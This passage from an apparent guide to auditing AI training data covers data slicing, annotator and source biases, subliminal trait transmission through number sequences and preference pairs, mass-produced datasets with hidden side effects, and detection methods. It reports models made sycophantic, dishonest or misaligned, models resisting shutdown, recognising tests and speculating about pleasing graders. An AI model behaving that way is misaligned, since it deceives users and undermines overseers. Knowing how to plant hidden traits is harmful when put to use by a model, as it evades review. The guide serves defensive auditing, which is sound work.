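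## Breaking the figures down by group, annotator and source

Opposite length preferences on factual and advice prompts cancel out in an average, but they appear when an auditor scores the two kinds of prompt separately. Each kind is a slice, a subset of the data whose examples share a property such as topic, annotator or source dataset. The auditor can compute any of the earlier figures for a slice, including the longer answer's win rate and a reward model's accuracy.

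### Choosing and measuring slices

The auditor should list the slices before looking at any results. Otherwise the auditor can easily notice a subset that looks bad by chance and then think of a reason for it. The recorded fields are a good start: topic, language, annotator, contractor, source dataset, and the models that wrote the responses. The list should also include features that earlier tests flagged. For every slice, including those that look fine, the auditor should report its size, its figure and a confidence interval, and should show the worst slice's figure next to the overall average.

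The size matters because small slices give imprecise figures. For an accuracy p measured on n pairs, a 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) either way:

| Pairs in the slice | Interval at 75% accuracy | Interval corrected for 20 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±2.7 points | ±4.1 points |
| 200 | ±6.0 points | ±9.3 points |
| 50 | ±12.0 points | ±18.5 points |

The last column applies the Bonferroni correction, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.02. Without a correction, the worst slice will nearly always look alarming. If a reward model had a true accuracy of 75% on each of 20 slices of 50 pairs, its measured accuracy on the worst slice would still average about 64%.

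Splitting the data by several properties at once leaves few pairs in each slice. Ten topics, five annotator groups and four sources make 200 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 pairs averages only 50 per combination. The auditor can merge some slices or collect more labels for the most important ones. A normal score on a small slice doesn't rule out a problem, since 75% on 50 pairs is compatible with a true accuracy of 63%.

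### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on whichever group in a fixed list it handles worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) used it to measure the effect of a known artifact in MultiNLI, the link between negation words and the "false" label. The paper divided the examples into six groups, according to which of the three labels they had and whether they contained a negation word. BERT scored 82.5% on the whole test set but only 65.7% on its worst group. The smallest group, true sentences with a negation word, made up 0.7% of the training data, so even a complete failure on a group that small would barely lower the average.

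Defining the groups by both the feature and the label was important. If most sentences with a negation word are false, a model that calls them all false will do well on the negation slice as a whole, even though it gets every true sentence in that slice wrong. In preference data, the corresponding groups for length are pairs where the longer response won and pairs where the shorter one won.

Accuracy in each group also needs to be measured on held-out examples. BERT was at least 99.9% accurate in every group on its training data, so the problem didn't show up there.

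Sagawa and colleagues then trained the model to minimise the average loss of the worst group instead of the loss over all examples. This barely helped until they also stopped training early, which kept the model from fitting every example perfectly. Worst-group accuracy then reached 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training stopped early, and the overall average fell by only 1.4 points. The group's low score was therefore not due only to hard examples. The exact figures are dated because they come from a 2019 model, but worst-group accuracy is still a useful measure.

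### Annotators outside the training set

A random split puts work by the same annotators in both the training and test sets. If an annotator has habits that go with certain labels, a model can learn those habits and score well on that person's other examples. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) looked for this in MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Annotators wrote the text in all three, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

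When BERT's input included who wrote each example, its accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. It rose by 1.6 points on MultiNLI and by 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, though the CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance. Geva and colleagues then built test sets, each from the work of five annotators who had not contributed to the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on all five of these sets than on random test sets of the same size. Each set had only about 40 to 130 questions, so the size of each drop is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain all five. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in only about half the cases.

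A drop could also mean that the new annotators wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues took test sets each written by one prolific annotator and moved 10 to 30% of the examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. If the questions were simply harder, this should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had benefited from training on examples in the annotator's style. On MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests the differences there were mostly due to difficulty.

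To run this test on preference data, the auditor puts all of one person's comparisons on the same side of the split and compares the result with the result from a random split of equal size. If several people judged the same pair, all their judgments of it must also stay on one side, which may mean discarding some labels.

Each annotator also needs enough comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged four times by a pool of 227 annotators. Keeping one judgement per comparison leaves an average of 46 per annotator, and sampling a tenth of the comparisons at random would cut that to about five. To avoid this, *ResponseRank* samples whole annotators instead of individual comparisons.

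Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a small reward model on 25 random subsets each of PRISM and Community Alignment, keeping each user's choices together. They compared its predictions for users in the training data with those for unseen users. On Community Alignment, it did markedly worse on unseen users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. The breakdown therefore can't separate the effect of education from that of the recruitment wave.

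In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors of the reward model's performance was which language models had written the two responses. The reward model had learned that certain models' answers usually win, and it did much worse on unseen pairs in which one of those models lost. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on user groups or response models left out of the training data.

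### Annotators' backgrounds

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses from a shared pool of gender-related prompts. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. (The statistical model behind these figures works with odds, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not points on the scale.)

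These differences carried over into trained models. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models on one group's ratings at a time and had GPT-4o mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness was nearly 5 points higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and in models trained on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

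However, members of the same group often disagreed. Within each group, agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. A breakdown by gender or politics therefore shows how the average differs between groups rather than a view that everyone in a group shares.

Dataset makers often combine several people's ratings into one label, which makes such a breakdown impossible and can also weaken the training signal. Raters in this study disagreed on 85% of the responses. Training on every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for only the responses on which everyone agreed. That last set was much smaller, which may partly explain its poor result. But averaging the ratings also leaves one label per response, and it lowered the score by 0.229, so the number of labels does not fully explain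 the differences.

Other studies differ on how much background matters. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes earlier research on toxicity labels in which real demographic groups improved predictions no more than randomly shuffled ones, but reaches a different conclusion using the same data. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements on which of two actions was preferable. The rate at which people chose the action that showed a given trait was similar across demographic groups. But that rate is an average over many scenarios, so two groups could have the same rate and still disagree about individual cases.

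Groups may also differ in what they ask. PRISM's 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, chose their own topics, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that some topics were significantly more common in some groups. A difference between two groups' labels could therefore come from the topics, so an auditor should compare the groups within each topic. This is possible with PRISM because it links every rating to an anonymous ID and a detailed profile. Few datasets do the same, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

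### Merged sources

When developers merge datasets, an example's origin can become a clue to its label, even if each dataset is sound on its own. Suppose a developer merges two sets of 5,000 prompts each to teach a model when to refuse. In the first set, 90% of the prompts should be refused, and in the second, 10% should. The merged labels split 50/50. But a model that can recognise the source, perhaps from punctuation or length, can be right 90% of the time by refusing everything from the first set and nothing from the second. Within either set, punctuation and length may have no relation to the right answer.

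In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this effect using chest X-rays from four hospital datasets. They trained one model to detect a disease using one hospital's images, and another using the same images plus a second hospital's. They then tested both models on four groups of patients, those with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital. When they kept the number of training images constant, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

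The hospitals had different disease rates. Pneumonia, for example, appeared in 6.8% of the images in one dataset and 1.3% in another, so a model that could tell the hospitals apart could use the hospital to help predict the diagnosis. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups where guessing from the hospital gives the right answer and fell where it gives the wrong one, as one would expect if the model used this shortcut.

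Text can also reveal its source this clearly, as the seven systems' descriptions of emotions did. An auditor of merged data can count the labels in each source, train a classifier to predict the source from the text, and report accuracy for every combination of source and label.

### Chunky post-training

Language model developers may combine dozens of datasets in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each dataset has a purpose, such as teaching the model to write code or to refuse dangerous requests, but its prompts also tend to share a style. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn to associate the behaviour a dataset teaches with the style of its prompts. For example, when asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

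Murray and colleagues built SURF, a tool to find such failures from a model's answers alone. The user describes a kind of failure, such as contradicting a true statement. A language model then writes roughly 360 prompts from random combinations of features, such as formal wording or a question about science, and another model scores how badly the tested model's answers fail, from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts that led to the worst failures become more likely in the next round, and the search typically runs for up to 20 rounds.

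A second tool, TURF, searches the training data for the cause. It describes the faulty response as a list of features, picks those most responsible for the failure, and finds the 1,000 closest matches among the features of training responses. It then counts how often each feature appears in the corresponding prompts. If the failing prompt has one of the most frequent features, that feature is the suspected trigger.

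TURF needs access to the training data, so Murray and colleagues applied it to Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, which published the full set of about 940,000 examples. They traced several odd behaviours to particular parts of it:

| Part of the data | Pattern in that part | Behaviour of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A coding dataset | Contains 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" | Answers formally worded language questions with code |
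| A mathematics dataset | 23% of prompts use LaTeX, a typesetting code, and 65% of responses use a Python mathematics library | Invents the output of Python code that it can't run |
| About 250 questions about inventions | Every question credits the wrong inventor, and the response says so | Denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod |
| 220 questions about the model's identity | The answer names Ai2 as the creator | Sometimes credits Ai2 with other companies' models |

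The examples in each row may all be reasonable, and the patterns are too rare to affect totals for the whole mixture. Counting by source makes the patterns much easier to find. LaTeX, for instance, appears in only 0.07% of the prompts in the other mathematics datasets. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the Python library 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

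SURF also found failures in closed models. Of the 75 final prompts it produced for each model, 52% led to a wrongful contradiction from Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% from GPT-5.1 and 9% from Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced these. SURF searches for prompts that cause trouble, so the figures are not failure rates for ordinary use. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions its Claude models normally receive, made the failures much rarer. Outsiders can't confirm that merged datasets caused the failures, because they don't have the companies' training data.

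### The two parts of the Helpful and Harmless data

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, combines a helpfulness dataset with a harmlessness dataset. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited the two separately in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024). In the helpfulness dataset, which makes up about 73% of the data, workers asked a model for assistance and chose the more helpful of two responses. In the harmlessness dataset, they tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the more harmful of the two, so the other was labelled "chosen".

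In the harmless part, then, "chosen" only means "less harmful than the alternative". Chehbouni and colleagues read a random sample of 4,200 chosen responses from this part. Only 11.8% were what one would want, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. Sampling error is at most about 1.5 points, but only one person labelled each response.

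By this estimate, about 12% of the chosen responses in the whole dataset are harmful. A reviewer who checked only whether each chosen response was better than the rejected one could approve nearly all of them.

Among words for groups of people, "young" and "American" are also more common in the helpful part, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part. A model could therefore learn to treat mentions of certain groups as a sign of a harmful request. Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, an old model with no earlier safety training, on the full dataset. It refused 34% of the safe prompts in a standard test, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone.

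A second test inserted 50 identity terms into the same prompts, and refusal rates varied widely by term. The model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those with the word "Hispanic", but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older".

Chehbouni and colleagues then removed every training example whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms and trained the model again. The retrained model refused fewer safe prompts about almost every group, which supports their explanation. But it also refused fewer unsafe prompts (49%, down from 61%), so it had become less likely to refuse in general. The refusal rates are approximate, because the test searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and could count an apology for not understanding as a refusal.

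### Automatic slice discovery

All of these breakdowns depend on someone thinking of the right slice of the data. Slice discovery algorithms search for slices automatically. The algorithm in *Domino* (2022) represents each example as a list of numbers and groups similar examples that a model gets wrong. A person then looks at each group and describes what its members have in common.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such descriptions are accurate. Fifteen computer science students each looked at sets of 20 photos and described in writing where an image recognition model seemed to fail. The sets came from Domino, a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, or a random sample of the model's errors. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on a separate sample of matching photos was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy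 for that type of object. Of the descriptions based on Domino, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

Slices with an obvious theme were no more reliable than the rest. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Because the algorithms select for errors, they could return a dozen failures involving broccoli on pizza even if the model recognises broccoli in most such photos. People also interpreted the slices differently, and all three participants who saw a given slice described the same group only 25% of the time.

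*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats automatic discovery as a source of hypotheses. To test one, an auditor has to gather all the examples that fit the description, including those the model gets right, and should use data that the algorithm did not search. A long list of bad slices may also come from a single cause. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that fixing one slice improved performance on others that overlapped with it.

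## Finding out what training on the data does

Some effects of a dataset appear only in the model trained on it, often in behaviour that has little to do with the dataset's subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in withstanding adversarial agents, such as simulated scammers. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

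Removing the training hurt performance on Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. Opus 4.8 didn't repeat its predecessor's misconduct, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. The two models differ in other ways too, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the training had helped.

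OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Its offline tests had generally looked good, and users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks. It launched the update because of the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

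The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also relied partly on these ratings, so they probably shared the bias that the tests were needed to detect, just as a held-out set shares the artifacts of the training set.

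### Traits carried by number sequences

Developers often train a "student" model on text written by a "teacher" model. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, showed that the student can pick up one of the teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to that trait. They call this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that didn't fit a strict number format, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. A copy trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no comparable shift.

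Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Earlier research found that training a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, so Cloud and colleagues used a GPT-4.1 model trained on such code as a teacher. They removed any of the teacher's answers that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining answers still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral prompts such as "hey I feel bored", compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers.

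They repeated the experiment with worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They kept only solutions with the correct answer and had GPT-4.1 discard any that hinted at misalignment. The two filters removed 56% of the teacher's solutions. About 8% of the student's answers to neutral prompts were still misaligned, and some recommended murder. An auditor who checked the mathematics row by row would have approved this dataset.

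Cloud and colleagues looked for traces of the traits by reading the most frequent outputs, asking a language model to classify the examples, and putting examples into a model's prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably revealed a trait. In the third test, the model's stated preferences stayed at their usual level, so putting the examples in the prompt did not have the effect that training on them had.

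Transmission depends on the student and teacher having the same base model, or base models that behave very similarly. Training on numbers from one model did not reliably pass its preference to a different model. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this condition. In a simple version of the argument, the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small step a. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about Ja, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJa, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is

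a · (ηJᵀJa) = η|Ja|²

This is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student towards the teacher or, in rare cases, sideways, even if the input is unrelated to the trait. If the two models start from different parameters, the same J no longer applies to both, and the argument fails.

The theorem covers a single small training step, so it doesn't predict how strong a trait will be after full training. In open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, some animal preferences spread and others did not, for unknown reasons. The prompts were also much simpler than those in commercial training. Still, the results give auditors a good reason to record which model wrote each response and which base model that model came from, because the risk may not be visible in the text.

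### Weak signals that add up

Preference pairs can teach a model a hidden trait even if nobody wrote them for that purpose. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) selected pairs from existing preference data according to how each pair correlated with a target trait, such as a fondness for an animal or an evil persona. Each correlation was weak, but all were in the same direction, and together they had a strong effect on the trained model.

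Suppose the chosen response shows more of a trait than the rejected one, by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. If the differences are normally distributed, the chosen response has more of the trait in 52% of pairs, which is too close to half for a reader to notice. But over 10,000 pairs, the average difference is 0.05 × √10,000 = 5 standard errors above zero, a clear enough signal that training on all of them can pick it up.

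A test of single features could find such a tilt if the auditor could measure the trait in each response. But here the signal is how much more probable a response becomes when a model has the trait, so there may be no word or format to count.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used the same approach to select subsets of Tulu 2.5, a real preference dataset, that made models sycophantic or misaligned. Unlike the preference for owls, these effects also appeared in models outside the teacher's family, so using a different base model doesn't fully protect against them. Researchers selected the pairs deliberately in both studies, so the results don't indicate how often a developer's normal filtering would produce such a subset by accident.

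### Thousands of ordinary-looking datasets

Until recently, researchers knew of only dozens of datasets with surprising side effects, which they had built by hand or found by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search and collected 6,575 such datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers. Training a model on one of these datasets must make it show a particular behaviour more often, but the data should look ordinary and a reader shouldn't expect the effect. The collection covers eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, excusing drunk driving and speaking like someone from the nineteenth century.

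Language models judged the datasets during the search, so the search could have produced data that scored well only because of the judges' mistakes. Ye and colleagues therefore rescored all 9,119 candidates with models that had not been used in the search, and kept 72% of them.

One dataset opens with questions about leftover chicken, taco seasoning and how to explain carrying the one in addition. After training on it, a small Qwen model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine, "You can definitely drive home". The same answer went on to advise against driving for 24 hours, so training may have damaged the small model's coherence as well as its caution. Of the model's 80 test answers, 27 showed at least some sign of encouraging drunk driving. Three language models read the dataset and chose from the eight behaviours, but none identified this one.

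Many of the effects are weak. To qualify, a dataset had to raise the behaviour score above the 95% confidence interval for the untrained model, and at least three test answers had to show some sign of the behaviour. One dataset qualified with exactly three such answers out of 96. Ye and colleagues later found that ordinary training data also passes this test for some behaviours, so some datasets in the collection may have no special effect.

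They then released a second collection of 6,915 datasets covering 18 behaviours. To be included, a dataset also had to score at least three standard deviations above the average of 40 models trained on random ordinary data. When they retrained a model on each of 540 datasets from this collection, 66% met the stricter standard again. Of those, 96% caused at least one other behaviour on the list, and the average was four others.

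### What people and models can foresee

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine learning researchers to read some of the original datasets and guess which of the eight behaviours each one caused. They excluded four people who got an obvious example wrong. The other 21 made 168 guesses about 64 datasets. They saw ten rows of each dataset, could open the rest, and spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each guess. Ye and colleagues also gave the test to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

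The results depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer:

| Answers from | Any effect of the dataset counts | Only the intended effect counts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always answering "resists shutdown" | about 67% | 12.5% |
| 21 researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The study's original scoring accepted only the behaviour that the search had targeted. But all 64 datasets also caused at least one other behaviour, so a researcher could name a real side effect and get no credit. Ye and colleagues therefore accepted any behaviour that a dataset caused. This raised the score for random guessing to 50%, because about four of the eight answers were now correct for a typical dataset.

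The broader scoring has a different flaw. About two-thirds of the datasets made the model resist shutdown more often, so someone who gave that answer every time would have outscored the researchers without reading anything. GPT-5.6 Sol benefited from this. It did not name the intended effect in 82 trials. In 64 of those it answered "resists shutdown", which was correct 44 times. Under the narrow scoring, always giving that answer is no better than guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol's 57% under the narrow scoring is therefore stronger evidence that it found real clues in the data than its 86% under the broader scoring.

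Under both scorings, the model did much better than the researchers, who did slightly better than chance. The researchers beat chance by 13 points under the broad scoring and 8 under the narrow one, each with a 95% interval about 14 points wide. They probably had some ability to foresee the effects, but not much. They did worst on the datasets that looked most natural, beating chance by only 7 points under the broad scoring.

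The study was easier than a real audit in that participants knew every dataset had an effect and chose from a short list, but it was also harder because the search had favoured datasets whose effects are difficult to predict.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the language models used as judges, that many effects are modest, and that some disappear on retraining. They tested only single-turn conversations, and their datasets are synthetic and much smaller than those used for commercial models. The collection shows that many such datasets can exist, but not that they are common in practice.

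### Trial fine-tunes

The most direct test is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the dataset and see how it responds to many prompts outside the dataset's subject. Copies trained on the same amount of ordinary data, as in Ye and colleagues' stricter rule, are a better control than the untrained model, because almost any training changes some behaviours. Repeating the training with different random seeds helps separate a stable effect from one due to chance.

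Training a small model on 150 examples costs little, but broad behavioural testing can be expensive. For each model it audited, Anthropic ran about 2,600 sessions in which another AI model probed the audited model's behaviour. The sessions used about 1,300 scenarios, and a judge model scored the results on several dozen measures.

Detecting a rare behaviour requires many test prompts, just as finding a rare fault requires reading many rows. If none of 80 answers shows a behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

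Testing only the finished model can also miss an effect. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tracked animal preferences throughout training in five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some preferences rose sharply and then faded. A developer who stops training earlier or later than in the trial could therefore get a different result, so testing several checkpoints makes sense.

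A small model takes less compute to train, but it may not behave like the larger one. Ye and colleagues trained five other models on their datasets, and 72% of the datasets increased the intended behaviour in all five. Among the datasets whose effects all three language models had been wrong about, only 53% did. These figures use the original, looser standard, so they may overstate how well the effects carry over. The choice of model matters even more for subliminal effects, because a trial on a different base model could show no effect even when the intended model would pick up the trait.

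The auditor should also train one copy on the full mixture and another on the mixture without the new dataset. In the GPT-4o case, each change had looked good alone, and the problem may have come from combining them. A dataset that has a strong effect alone may also have little effect as a small part of a large mixture.

Even a large trial covers only the behaviours that someone thought to test. OpenAI missed sycophancy partly because none of its release checks measured it. Capable models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Opus 4.8 could easily distinguish most of Anthropic's simulated audit sessions from real use. Somewhat reassuringly, its behaviour changed only modestly when Anthropic suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

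Developers can find unexpected behaviours by reading what a model writes during training. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Opus 4.8, used another Claude model to summarise them and flag anything surprising, and had researchers review the results. In roughly one episode in a thousand, the model speculated about what would please a grader, even where that differed from what the task was meant to achieve.

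### Persona vectors

Ye and colleagues mention persona vectors among the interpretability methods that researchers have adapted to screen data before training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that separates text showing a trait, such as flattery, from text without it. An auditor can run the model on each response in a dataset and measure how far the model's activity lies in that direction. Training on responses that score much higher than the model's own answers to the same prompts might strengthen the trait.

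The method requires access to the model's internal activity and a set of contrasting texts for each trait. Scoring a response requires no training, so screening a large dataset should take much less compute than a series of trial fine-tunes. But a persona vector covers only the trait it was built for. It may also miss subliminal effects, because it measures the model's activity while the model reads the data. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, reading the number sequences did not change the model's stated preferences, although its internal activity could have changed without affecting its answers.

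### Recovering a hidden trait as text

An auditor who doesn't know which trait to look for can try SALVE, a method Hu and colleagues introduced in September 2026. It searches for an instruction that would make the original model likely to write the responses in the dataset. If a teacher model wrote them under the instruction "You love cats", the search should return something similar.

The reasoning rests on the loss used in fine-tuning, which is low when a model finds the responses probable. Let s* be the teacher's instruction and s any other. If the model's parameters stay fixed, the expected loss is

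L(s) = H + D(p(y | x, s*) ‖ p(y | x, s))

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and both terms are averages over the prompts. H is the unavoidable randomness in the teacher's responses, which doesn't depend on s. D is the KL divergence, which measures how much the distributions of responses under the two instructions differ. D is never negative and is zero when s equals s*, so no other instruction can fit the data better.

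Trying every possible text is impossible, so SALVE approximates the search in three steps:

1. It keeps the model's parameters fixed and learns a "soft prompt", a list of 128 numerical vectors that takes the place of a written instruction and makes the responses more probable.
2. It asks the model to state its instruction in words.
3. It builds up the text one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best fit a sample of the data.

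Hu and colleagues tested this on number sequences from a Qwen model that they had instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When they gave the model the recovered texts as instructions, it chose the right animal 88% of the time on average, compared with 98% under the original instructions and 5% under the default instructions. Seven other search methods never named the animal. An earlier method that also asks the model to put a soft prompt into words succeeded 17 times, so this step seems to matter more than the sentence-by-sentence search.

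SALVE also recovered the trait from some datasets that had failed to pass it on to a student. Changing how the student was trained could make the trait appear. A positive result therefore means the data may carry a trait, but a trial fine-tune is still needed to find out whether the planned training will transmit it.

SALVE requires access to the model's parameters to learn the soft prompt. In addition to that learning, the default search scores up to 768 candidate texts on 256 examples each, or about 197,000 evaluations. This is feasible for a 7-billion-parameter model but takes much more compute for the largest models.

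The mathematical argument assumes that one instruction produced all the responses and that nobody filtered them, which is rarely true of real datasets. But SALVE still described the hidden traits in the selected parts of Tulu 2.5, where no teacher had written the responses, so it can work when these assumptions don't hold. If only a small part of a dataset carries a trait, the text that best fits the whole dataset will probably describe the dataset's ordinary style. An auditor could reduce this problem by running SALVE on each source separately.

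### Forecasts by language models

Asking a language model to predict a dataset's side effects takes much less compute than training on the data. The auditor gives it the data, or a sample if the dataset is too large, and asks how training might change a model's behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that a strong model can detect clues that experts miss.

Forecasts are much less precise, however, without a list of possible answers. Ye and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 suggest up to four side effects for each of their 6,575 datasets. Another copy of the model compared the best suggestion with the intended effect. It found a full match for 19% of the datasets, a partial match for 37%, a weak or ambiguous match for 25% and no match for 19%. Some of the suggestions that missed the intended effect may have described other real effects.

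A single forecast can also be unreliable. When Ye and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice question with the options in a different order, one answer had a reliability of 0.67 out of 1, while the average of eight answers had a reliability of 0.94. The largest model they tried was not consistently the most accurate, so asking several different models may be more useful than paying for the most expensive one.

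The multiple-choice results don't show how often a forecaster would raise a false alarm about harmless data. Every dataset in the test had an effect, and Ye and colleagues left out the option "none of the above" because the models had chosen it too often in an early trial. Forecasts are therefore best used to choose which behaviours to test with a trial fine-tune. An auditor should not approve a dataset just because the forecast mentions nothing alarming.

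### Tracing behaviour back to examples

Data attribution estimates which training examples contributed to a behaviour that someone has already noticed. One approach uses gradients to estimate how the model's answer would change if a given example had more or less weight in training. Another trains many models on random subsets of the dataset and checks which examples tend to be present when the behaviour appears.

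The gradient approach and the approach based on random parts of the data both need the training data. The gradient approach also needs the model's parameters, and its estimates are only approximate for large models. The approach based on random parts measures the effect of training more directly, but it can require a great many training runs. It is simpler to search for training responses that resemble the model's faulty response, as Murray and colleagues did to trace odd behaviours in Tülu 3. This fails when the training data that caused the fault doesn't resemble the faulty response, as when training on a list of numbers leads to violent advice.

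Attribution to single examples also works poorly for effects that come from many weak signals. If 10,000 preference pairs contribute equally to a trait, each is responsible for 0.01% of it, and the top-ranked pairs may look no different from the rest. Adding up the estimates for each source or topic is more likely to reveal the cause.

An auditor can check a suspected source by retraining the model without it. If the behaviour disappears, but persists in a control run that removes the same amount of other data instead, the source is probably responsible. If the behaviour remains without the source, the source may still have contributed, because a second source may be enough to produce the behaviour on its own. The auditor would then need to retrain without both sources to detect their effect.

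## Repairing a dataset and auditing it again

Once an auditor has traced a bias to part of a dataset, the developers can drop those examples, rebalance the data, relabel it, collect more, or leave it unchanged and correct for the bias in training. The best choice depends on whether the labels are wrong, the mixture is unbalanced, or some kind of example is missing.

Dropping examples is quick and needs no new judgements, so it suits faulty rows and sources that add little. But examples often serve more than one purpose, so dropping them can also remove something useful. When Anthropic removed the training that had contributed to Claude Opus 4.7's dishonesty, the next model did worse at business. Audit-Prune left TruthfulQA with only one pair about politics.

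Rebalancing changes how much each example counts. In the Skywork data, when only one answer in a pair had list-style structure, that answer won 65.5% of the time. In 1,000 such pairs, the developers could discard 310 of the 655 wins at random, or count each of the 345 losses 1.9 times. Either change brings the win rate to 50%, but 50% is the right target only if structured answers are no better than plain ones. If they deserved to win 60% of the time, the balanced data would train a reward model to penalize structure.

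Relabelling changes only the labels and keeps the prompts and responses. It suits labels that are wrong for the dataset's purpose, such as LMArena votes against justified refusals. But someone has to know the better label, and new annotators may share the original annotators' habits.

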